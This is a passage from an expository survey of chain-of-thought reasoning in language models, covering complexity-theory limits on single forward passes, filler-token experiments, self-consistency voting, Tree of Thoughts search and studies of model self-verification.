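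Another problem starts with five cups, A to E, in a row. Each step swaps the cups in two positions, and the question is which cup ends up in position 1 after six swaps. Counting no longer works because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 turns A B C into B C A, while the reverse order gives C A B.

A network that writes nothing down could merge neighbouring swaps. One layer might combine the six swaps into three rearrangements, the next might reduce these to two, and a third might produce the overall result. At this rate, 1,000 swaps take ten layers and a million take twenty. A layer that merged more than two at once would cope with longer lists, but nobody knows a method that handles every length with a fixed number of layers. (With four cups or fewer, there is one.)

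A model that writes steps can record the row after each swap.

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| 3 and 5 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 3 | D E C B A |
| 1 and 2 | E D C B A |

The answer is E. Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap, so the thousandth line is no harder to work out than the first.

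Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each item on the list could rearrange the five objects in any way. Only the models that wrote steps solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. Written steps also provide a more detailed training signal, so as a control, Li and colleagues trained some models to predict every intermediate arrangement without feeding those predictions back in. These models did not solve the task either, so the extra training signal was not enough when the model could not use its earlier predictions as input.

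### What theorists proved

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit of logic gates to prove limits that hold for any weights. They sort problems into classes by the circuits or programs that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. In the definitions below, $n$ is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means no larger than some fixed power of $n$.

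- $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs.
- $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows majority gates, which test whether more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible.
- $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows depth to grow in proportion to $\log n$, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
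- $\mathsf{L}$ contains the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$.
- $\mathsf{P}$ contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- $\mathsf{P/poly}$ contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and any depth can solve, even if the circuits for different input lengths have nothing in common.

The coin problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The cup problem is in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and a 1986 theorem by David Barrington shows it is as hard as any problem in that class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ when they write no steps.

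Feng and colleagues studied two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving sets of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the set of possible numbers finite. They showed that if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, then for any number of layers $L$ and any polynomial $Q$, there is a problem size $n$ at which no transformer with $L$ layers and width (how many numbers the network holds for each token) at most $Q(n)$ can answer every problem correctly without written steps. With written steps, a transformer of constant size is enough for every $n$, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. Its steps look like ordinary working, such as simplifying an expression one operation at a time.

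Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of steps. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

and that, ignoring logarithmic factors, $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ also lies within $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$. $\mathsf{TIME}$ and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ refer to the running time and memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. By writing $t(n)$ tokens, then, a transformer can do anything that a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps. If $t(n)$ is a power of $n$, the upper limit on time is also a power of $n$, so polynomially many tokens give exactly the class $\mathsf{P}$.

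Merrill and Sabharwal let the numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues kept the precision fixed, as it is on real hardware, and found that a single pass can then solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. A single pass can't solve even the coin problem once the list is long enough.

Li and colleagues also showed that writing about $\log n$ tokens does not get a fixed-precision transformer beyond $\mathsf{AC}^0$. If the model chooses between two tokens at each step, $\log_2 n$ steps allow only $n$ different chains, and a circuit can follow all of them side by side. Longer chains do help, because a transformer can simulate any circuit by writing the output of one gate per token. In symbols,

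$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1],$$

where $\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)]$ contains the problems that circuits with about $T(n)$ gates can solve. The three entries in the second bracket are the number of tokens, the width and the precision, and the 1 means that precision stays constant.

| Tokens written before the answer | Slowly growing precision (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Fixed precision (Li and colleagues) |
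|---|---|---|
| None | Within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Within $\mathsf{AC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Within $\mathsf{L}$ | Within $\mathsf{AC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Includes the cup problem and every other process with a fixed number of states | Includes the same processes |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P/poly}$ |

Some of the limits depend on unproved assumptions. Arithmetic, linear equations and the cup problem are beyond a single pass only if $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, which most specialists believe. Merrill and Sabharwal also conclude that about $\log n$ tokens are too few to decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. This conclusion requires $\mathsf{L} \neq \mathsf{NL}$, where $\mathsf{NL}$ is the version of $\mathsf{L}$ in which the program may make lucky guesses. The same conclusion about the hardest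 problems in $\mathsf{P}$ requires $\mathsf{L} \neq \mathsf{P}$. The gain at fixed precision needs no such assumption, because mathematicians have proved that the coin problem lies outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$.

### From possible weights to trained models

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The negative theorems apply to all weights, but only once the input is long enough, and they don't establish the length at which a real model has too few layers.

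He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured where this happens in small transformers. Their main task used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Without written steps, a two-layer network could track about the first 8 items on a list, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Four-layer networks that wrote down every intermediate result were right on lists of every length tested, up to 128 items. When the experimenters replaced those steps with meaningless text, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

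Training did not always find weights that would have worked. In another of their tasks, each item combined a rearrangement of four objects with a move on a five-position dial. Some fixed-depth network can solve this task at every length, but without steps the trained networks got only a quarter of the 128-item lists right. He and colleagues also trained networks to write only some of the intermediate results, and these networks did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that the chain has to get longer as the input does. Failed training seems a more likely explanation, since a four-layer network can track about 30 items in one pass and should be able to track two or three between written results.

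He and colleagues put the main task into words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. With its full chain of thought, the model got 62% right for four rotations, 29% for eight, and at most 7.5% for longer lists, although written steps are in principle enough for lists of any length. Without a chain of thought, it scored at most 3% even on four rotations. Too few layers can't be the reason, because a far smaller network can learn to track 30 items in one pass.

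The same caution applies to their results on ordinary mathematics. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students. These drops show how heavily the models rely on their steps, but nobody knows how well models could do on such problems in a single pass with better training.

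### Meaningless tokens

Even a token with no content gives a model more computation, because every layer also runs at that token's position. The models that gained nothing from dots in 2022 had no training with them, so Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a model could learn to use them in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. In their main task, 3SUM, the model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because the first digits and the second digits each add up to 10.

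A small four-layer transformer solved every problem with 12 strings when a row of dots came before the answer. A model without dots scored 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as long. On a second task, matching pairs in a disguised list, models scored 78.7% without dots, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps, so the dots gave most of the benefit of written steps.

Dots can help with 3SUM because the work splits into independent pieces. The network can add a different pair of strings at each dot, all at the same time, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes any of the sums. Dots do not help with a long calculation that has to run in sequence, because a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit wider but no deeper. The model therefore stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

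The models learned to use dots only with special training. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written sums of pairs, which showed the model how to divide the work. When the model was trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than with no extra tokens. Accuracy was also no better when the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human working. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler. Pfau and colleagues thought current models were unlikely to benefit, but did not rule out that larger ones might.

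Some newer models do benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45%, rising to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the question and the answer. Placeholder Latin text also gave 51%, as did showing the problem five times. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus. Other models, including GPT-4.1, gained little or nothing. On a set of arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the competition problems, so filler produced only about an eighth of the gain from reasoning.

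*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, at the filler tokens. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number could be decoded from the model's internal values at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

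On a simpler task that required recalling only one fact, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal values at the filler tokens from one question into a second. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, so the filler positions held information that the model used. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as one would expect if the model uses filler positions to work on the question.

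The largest gain was on systems of equations, where DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61%. These problems have dependent steps, but the result is consistent with the theory, which allows a single pass to carry out a short sequence of steps through successive layers. Brauer and colleagues found the same sequence of intermediate values through the layers with and without filler, but with filler it was spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So filler seems to give the model more positions in which to do its usual single-pass calculation.

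### Steps that connect separate facts

Written steps can also help when a single pass has enough layers, because the model may never have learned the direct connection between a question and its answer. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate, but few texts connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two connections that are common in its training data.

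In symbols, suppose that $A$ influences $C$ only through $B$. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

A model that has seen $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$ can estimate both terms on the right, even if it has never seen $A$ with $C$. Prystawski and colleagues proved that estimating through intermediate variables reduces bias in a simplified case, where the variables form a chain and the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. For two distant variables, the best direct estimate is a uniform distribution. The indirect estimate is a mixture of the true distribution, with some weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the uniform one, so its squared bias is $(1-\lambda)^2$ times that of the direct estimate.

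They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 variables with random links between them. Each training text listed the values of a few variables that were close together in the network, and certain related pairs never appeared in the same text. When asked about one of these pairs, the models were more accurate if they first generated values for other variables, and they usually chose useful ones without help. Making them generate values for irrelevant variables did not improve accuracy.

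The benefit of generating intermediate variables depended on the training data. It made little difference if each text covered nearly all the variables. If the texts grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the models never learned reliable connections to chain together. For pairs that had appeared together in local texts, direct answers were already almost perfect. Models could learn a connection directly, but this took over three times as much training as learning the local connections and reasoning through them.

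This explanation combines parts of the latent-ability and imitation accounts. Each step reproduces a connection from the training data, but the steps can lead to a conclusion that the data never contained. The experiments used very simple worlds. Prystawski and colleagues think their findings apply more to prompts like "Let's think step by step" than to prompts with worked examples, which can themselves supply the pattern of reasoning.

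### When extra steps do harm

The model can also make a mistake at each written step. In the cup problem, later correct swaps never undo a mistake, because applying the same swap to two different rows always leaves them different. If a model gets 99% of its steps right, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 swaps without an error.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, analyse this trade-off for problems that a model solves by answering a series of smaller questions. Let $f$ be the model's answers, $g$ the correct answers, and $\ell$ a measure of how far apart two answers are. For an original question $X$, let $Q_f$ be the last small question the model reaches by relying on its own earlier answers, and $Q_g$ the one it would reach if all of those had been correct. Then the average error satisfies

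$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(Q_f), g(X)) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(Q_f), f(Q_g)) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(Q_g), g(Q_g)).$$

The last term is the error the model would make on the final question if every earlier step were right. Steps help because this error is small when the final question resembles the training data. The middle term is the error added when earlier mistakes lead the model to the wrong final question.

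A model can calculate 7 × 26 by finding 7 × 2 = 14, multiplying by 10 to get 140, finding 7 × 6 = 42, and adding to get 182. If it mistakenly starts with 7 × 2 = 15, the same method gives 192, turning an error of 1 into an error of 10. Zhang and colleagues proved that the effect of earlier mistakes can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step magnifies differences in its input. If that magnification has no limit, the final error can be arbitrarily large even when the model is nearly correct at every step. Writing out steps therefore helps when it turns an unfamiliar question into familiar ones and errors do not grow too fast. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, so their analysis leaves out the effects of sampling.

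### What this means for latent ability

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, but a model that writes out steps runs them many times in sequence, which can solve problems that a single forward pass cannot. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, no transformer can solve the cup problem for every length in one pass. A model that solves long lists by writing each row must have been able to update a row, but not necessarily to find the final answer internally. One can still call the whole ability latent because the model already had the weights for it, but the higher score doesn't show that the model could do the same in a single forward pass.

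It is harder to say how much of the gain on school mathematics comes from this extra capacity. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, and nobody has shown that large models have too few layers to solve them. The model may instead lack a direct connection between question and answer, as in the example of France's capital.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that studies of reasoning often mix up three things: the written text, the network's internal states, and the amount of serial computation. Wang thinks the evidence favours the view that reasoning happens mainly in the internal states, and treats the filler results as evidence that serial computation matters. That reading of the filler results seems mistaken, since dots add parallel computation without raising the limit on the number of dependent steps. But the distinction is useful for experiments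 that alter a written step midway, which should keep the amount of computation the same so that only the step's meaning changes.

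## Sampling, voting and tree search

Most of the 2022 experiments used greedy decoding, which builds one chain of thought by taking the most probable token at each step. The model also gives some probability to many other chains, and a program can sample them by picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. One prompt then produces many solutions, some right and some wrong, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

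### Voting over many chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, chose by counting. (This is a different Wang from the one whose group tested invalid worked examples.) They used the worked examples from the original chain-of-thought experiments and sampled $m$ chains for each question. If chain $i$ ends in the answer $a_i$, self-consistency returns the most frequent answer,

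$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if chain $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. With 40 samples per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and Codex's rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. The method needs no further training and no information about which answers are right.

Voting works when mistakes are spread across different answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.4 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.15. In 40 samples, the right answer should appear about 16 times and each wrong answer about 6 times, so the vote is correct well over 90% of the time, even though a single sample is usually wrong. With three samples, the chance of a correct result rises only to 46%, if ties are broken at random.

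If the right answer still has probability 0.4 but one wrong answer has 0.45, a vote over 40 samples is correct about 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample. With 1,000 samples, the vote is correct about 4% of the time. The program doesn't check the reasoning steps, so it can't detect that the most common answer depends on a mistake.

Voting picks the right answer only if it is already the model's most common one, though it can be well short of a majority. Weak models meet this condition less often. On GSM8K, voting raised LaMDA's accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%, but the accuracy of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

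Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model gave the chain. PaLM scored 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes, because its chains all had similar probabilities. These probabilities did not separate good solutions from bad ones, and were much less informative than how often an answer came up.

The result is some evidence of latent ability. Voting raised the share of problems PaLM solved by about 18 percentage points over greedy decoding. On those additional problems, the model was already more likely to produce the right answer than any other, but greedy decoding missed it. This is a narrow kind of latent ability, though, since voting cannot recover a solution that the model rarely produces.

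### Searching over partial solutions

Voting also needs short answers that match exactly, so it is little use for essays or for puzzles whose many correct solutions split the vote. Yao and colleagues' Tree of Thoughts avoids this problem by comparing partial solutions as the model builds them. Users must decide what counts as a step, how the model proposes steps, how it rates the resulting partial solutions, and in what order the program explores them.

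Yao and colleagues' best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. They defined a step as one operation on two of the numbers, so every solution has three steps. The program gives the model four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, and asks for possible first operations. Three possibilities for these numbers are below.

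| First operation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, as (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, as 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The program does not have the last column, so it prompts the model again to rate whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. The model tries a few calculations and outputs "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program does this three times for each set of numbers and adds up the ratings, which can be wrong.

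In breadth-first search, the program extends each partial solution it has kept by one operation, has the model rate the results and keeps the best $b$ of them. If $b$ is 1 and the model wrongly rates 4 + 9 = 13 highest, the program can't solve the puzzle. If $b$ is 5, the program will probably also keep 13 − 9 = 4, which leads to 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24. In depth-first search, the program extends one partial solution until the model rates it impossible, then goes back. If it had started with 4 + 9 = 13, it would abandon the remaining numbers 10, 13, 13, return to the original four and try 13 − 9.

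Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for the Game of 24 and depth-first search for crosswords. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) points out that a breadth-first search of fixed width never backtracks, because the program cannot return to a partial solution it has discarded. The method's most famous result, on the Game of 24, therefore involved no backtracking, even though the method is known for letting a model reconsider earlier choices.

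### What the search achieved

The test set was 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 ordered by how long people took to solve them, from shortest to longest. In the table of GPT-4's results, "best of 100" means a puzzle counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote over 100 chains of thought | 9% |
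| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, $b = 1$ | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, $b = 5$ | 74% |

More than half of the gain over a single chain of thought came at $b = 1$, when the program kept only one partial solution after each step. At that setting, the main difference from an ordinary chain of thought is that the model proposes several operations and rates them before going on. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed after the first operation. In an ordinary chain, the model settles on that operation after writing only a few tokens, and nothing stops it from continuing when a solution is no longer possible. Keeping five partial solutions instead of one added another 29 points.

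Backtracking mattered in the crosswords, which were 5-by-5 grids with ten clues. GPT-4 got about 16% of the words right with a chain of thought and 60% with depth-first search. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking, the figure fell to 20%. The complete search solved 4 of 20 crosswords, but it would have solved 7 if the program had always submitted the best grid it reached. One cause was that GPT-4 sometimes did not recognise an unusual word and judged its clue impossible, so the program abandoned correct grids.

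Tree search added little on ordinary school mathematics. On a sample of GSM8K problems, GPT-4's score rose from 86% with a chain of thought to 90% with Tree of Thoughts. Voting may do better on such problems with less compute. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) compares methods on GSM8K using Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A single chain scored 76.9%, a vote over 32 chains scored 87.3%, and Tree of Thoughts scored 83.0% with about twice the compute of the vote. One would expect this if search helps most when an early choice can ruin a solution without any visible sign. In most GSM8K problems, the next step is fairly obvious, and the wrong answers vary enough for a vote to remove them.

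### How much the model contributed

In Tree of Thoughts, the program stores the partial solutions and chooses between them. Sharon calls the language model "stateless" because it keeps nothing from one request to the next and only suggests next steps for a given partial solution or rates how promising that solution looks.

The results also depended on the model, because the search program helped a strong model far more than a weak one. With the same search, GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles and GPT-3.5 solved 19%. Yao and colleagues also tried having one model propose operations and the other rate them. The pair solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 rated, but only 31% when they swapped roles, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings. A very weak model often can't propose valid steps. Pendurkar and Sharon, whose search method appears later in this section, left the Game of 24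 out of their tests because a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced invalid operations more than 40% of the time.

The designers also contributed by choosing the steps, prompts and type of search separately for each puzzle. With a new kind of problem, the hardest part may be finding a good way to divide it into steps.

The final check also often happens outside the model. Sharon's survey lists 12 designs for tree search with language models, and in 10 of them a program or a simulated environment checks whether a finished solution is correct. The Game of 24 is one of these, since the program only has to check whether the expression equals 24.

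### Many guesses and a perfect check

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether the search was necessary. They asked GPT-4 for direct answers to the same 100 puzzles and checked each answer with a sound verifier, an outside program that judges every solution correctly. If the answer was wrong, they sent the same prompt again. GPT-4 solved 5% of the puzzles with one answer, 28% with up to 15, 42% with up to 25 and 70% with up to 150. They estimated that Tree of Thoughts costs about as much per puzzle as 150 chains of thought, which are longer than direct answers. On these figures, repeated guessing solved almost as many puzzles as the search and cost no more.

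The verifier gave guessing an advantage, however. It knew for certain whether a finished answer was right, while the tree search had to choose between unfinished ones using GPT-4's fallible ratings. Sampling with a sound verifier measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If independent samples each solve a particular problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

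A high pass@k shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it could identify it among its samples. This limitation matters less in the Game of 24, where anyone can check the arithmetic, than in a GSM8K word problem, where a sound verifier would already need the correct answer.

Yao and colleagues' best-of-100 scores had the same advantage but were much lower, at 33% for direct answers and 49% for chains of thought. The number of samples can't explain the difference, because Stechly and colleagues' scores at 25 and 150 samples suggest a score of over 60% at 100. The lack of written steps in Stechly and colleagues' test can't explain it either, since Yao and colleagues' direct answers did worse than their chains of thought.

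The most likely reason is that Yao and colleagues' samples were more alike. If each chain had had an independent 4% chance of solving any given puzzle, 100 chains would have solved 98% of the puzzles. They solved only half, so most of GPT-4's successes must have been on a limited group of puzzles. Yao and colleagues put five solved puzzles in the prompt and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens. Stechly and colleagues' prompt had no solved examples. Solved examples and a low temperature both tend to make a model repeat itself, so its samples cover fewer possibilities. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 between the two studies, and the published scores are not enough to separate these causes.

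Comparing methods within one study is therefore safer. In Yao and colleagues' tests, search scored 25 points higher than the best of 100 chains picked by a perfect checker, at about 1.6 times the cost. This is fairly good evidence that the search did more than add guesses. Stechly and colleagues plausibly suggest that it helped because the model generates only single steps, which the program combines. They doubt that this will work beyond the simplest toy problems.

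### When the model checks itself

In a second experiment, Stechly and colleagues replaced the sound verifier with GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote an answer, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the answer, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. They tested it on the Game of 24, graph colouring (colouring a set of points so that no two linked points match), Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks by legal moves) and "Mystery Blocksworld" (Blocksworld with the names disguised). The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each domain.

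| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks at once | GPT-4 checks in written steps | Sound verifier, 15 fresh guesses | Sound verifier names first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 53 | 68 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four tasks when GPT-4 gave its verdict immediately. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, often on the false grounds that two points of the same colour were linked. With a sound verifier, the loop would have accepted every correct first answer and scored at least 16%.

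GPT-4 did much better on the Game of 24 when the prompt told it to check its answers step by step. Its verdicts went from 87.0% to 98.8% correct, and the share of puzzles solved rose from 3% to 32%, not far below the 38% with a sound verifier. Working out an expression such as (9 + 10) − (4 − 9) takes several dependent steps, so it isn't surprising that writing them out helps with checking as well as solving. The step-by-step checks took about 17 times as much output, however. In graph colouring, where a check involves comparing many pairs of points, GPT-4 still rejected most of the correct solutions even when it wrote out the steps.

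Stechly and colleagues concluded that detailed feedback hardly matters if the verifier is sound, because fresh guesses did about as well as guesses informed by earlier mistakes. Blocksworld looks like an exception, where GPT-4 apparently made good use of the detailed feedback. It solved 60% of problems when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the verifier identified the first error.

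In an earlier Blocksworld study from the same laboratory, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that GPT-4 approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. They counted only the last plan of each run, and a run stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the count left out any invalid plans GPT-4 had correctly rejected earlier. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prepared set of plans, it approved 64 of 345 invalid ones, or 19%. The earlier study's comparison of whole systems is more reliable than its count of approved plans. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems alone, 55% when it checked itself and 88% with a sound verifier. Valmeekam and colleagues add that the gain from self-checking may have come partly from the extra attempts.

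Similar problems appeared in school mathematics. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on a sample of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it made a right answer wrong more often than it corrected a wrong one.

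Huang and colleagues traced several previously reported gains from self-correction to outside help. In some experiments, the program used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. On multiple-choice questions, even random guessing would improve under such a rule, because each rejected answer leaves fewer options.

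In another case, the request for a revision contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. The task was to write text that included a given list of concepts, and self-correction had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

Huang and colleagues also tested "debate", in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after producing nine responses between them. A vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%, so debate had no advantage over voting, which takes less computation.

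The losses from self-correction varied with the wording of the prompt. After one review, GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 88.0% with the default wording, but only to 91.0% with a different wording, a loss of one question in a sample of 200. So the experiments are better evidence that these models gained nothing from reviewing their answers than that reviewing always does harm. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

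### Letting ordinary code do the searching

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) objected to calling a language model at every step of a search. A search algorithm is sound if it returns only valid solutions, and complete if it always finds a solution when one exists. Tree of Thoughts is neither sound, because the model may propose an illegal step, nor complete, because the model may fail to propose the right step and the program discards most of the alternatives to save money.

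The Game of 24 is also very small. The first operation uses one of 6 pairs of numbers in at most 6 ways, which gives 36 possibilities. Each of these allows at most 18 second operations, and each result of those allows at most 6 third operations. Including the starting position, the total is

$$1 + 36 + 648 + 3{,}888 = 4{,}573$$

positions. A laptop can go through all of them in a few thousandths of a second.

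Katz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write two short Python functions, one to list every position reachable in one operation and the other to test whether a position is a solution. They needed two or three requests, and a person checked the code. A standard breadth-first search then solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles on the list and correctly reported that the remaining one had no solution. The whole run took 2 to 7 seconds, about as long as a single call to GPT-4. Tree of Thoughts needs roughly 100 calls per puzzle, or about 136,000 for the full list.

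This is a much better way to solve the Game of 24, and it shows that GPT-4's 74% success rate was not limited by ignorance of the rules. GPT-4 could state the rules correctly in code, yet it needed a hundred calls and a purpose-built program to apply them over three steps, and it still failed on about a quarter of the puzzles.

The approach works only where someone can express the problem exactly. Katz and colleagues also solved all 20 crosswords, but they assumed that the search would start with ten candidate answers for each clue, including the correct one. Finding candidates is much of the difficulty of a crossword, and GPT-4 did this in Yao and colleagues' version. Tree of Thoughts was meant for problems like this, where no simple function can list the possible steps or recognise a good one.

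### Search with newer models

Researchers have since looked for cheaper ways to guide the search. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, stopped asking the model for ratings and used the probabilities that it produces anyway when it writes a step. For a partial solution $s$, let $g(s)$ be the number of steps so far and $\pi(s)$ the probability that the model gives to that whole sequence of steps. The program always extends the partial solution with the lowest value of

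$$\frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}.$$

The program prefers short, probable lines of reasoning, but moves to another branch when the current one becomes improbable. Pendurkar and Sharon proved a limit on how long the search can take. If the sampled tree contains a finished answer four steps deep with probability 0.1, the program will reach some finished answer after extending at most 4/0.1 = 40 partial solutions. The limit doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

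They compared the method with a depth-first search on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the budget was large enough for the depth-first search to finish, the new method did at least as well on every task. The largest difference was on a set of artificial logic problems, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.4% with the new method and 49.0% with the depth-first search. The two methods also explore the tree in different orders, so these results don't show that self-ratings are worthless. On a sorting task where neither method used ratings, the new one still did better with three of the four models, so some of its advantage comes from the order. The budgets were small, and it's unclear whether the result would hold for a large model whose ratings are more accurate.

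Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tested Qwen3 14B, an open model with an optional "thinking mode" in which it writes a long chain of thought before each reply. With thinking off, the model solved 3 of 50 Blocksworld problems alone. With tree search, it solved none at first, and 11 at best after Hamm and Ajanovic reworked the prompt and added an example explaining a rule the model kept breaking. With thinking on, it solved 23 of 50 alone and 47 of 50 with tree search. The tree search ran only on problems with solutions of eight moves or fewer, so part of the increase from 23 to 47 may come from easier problems.

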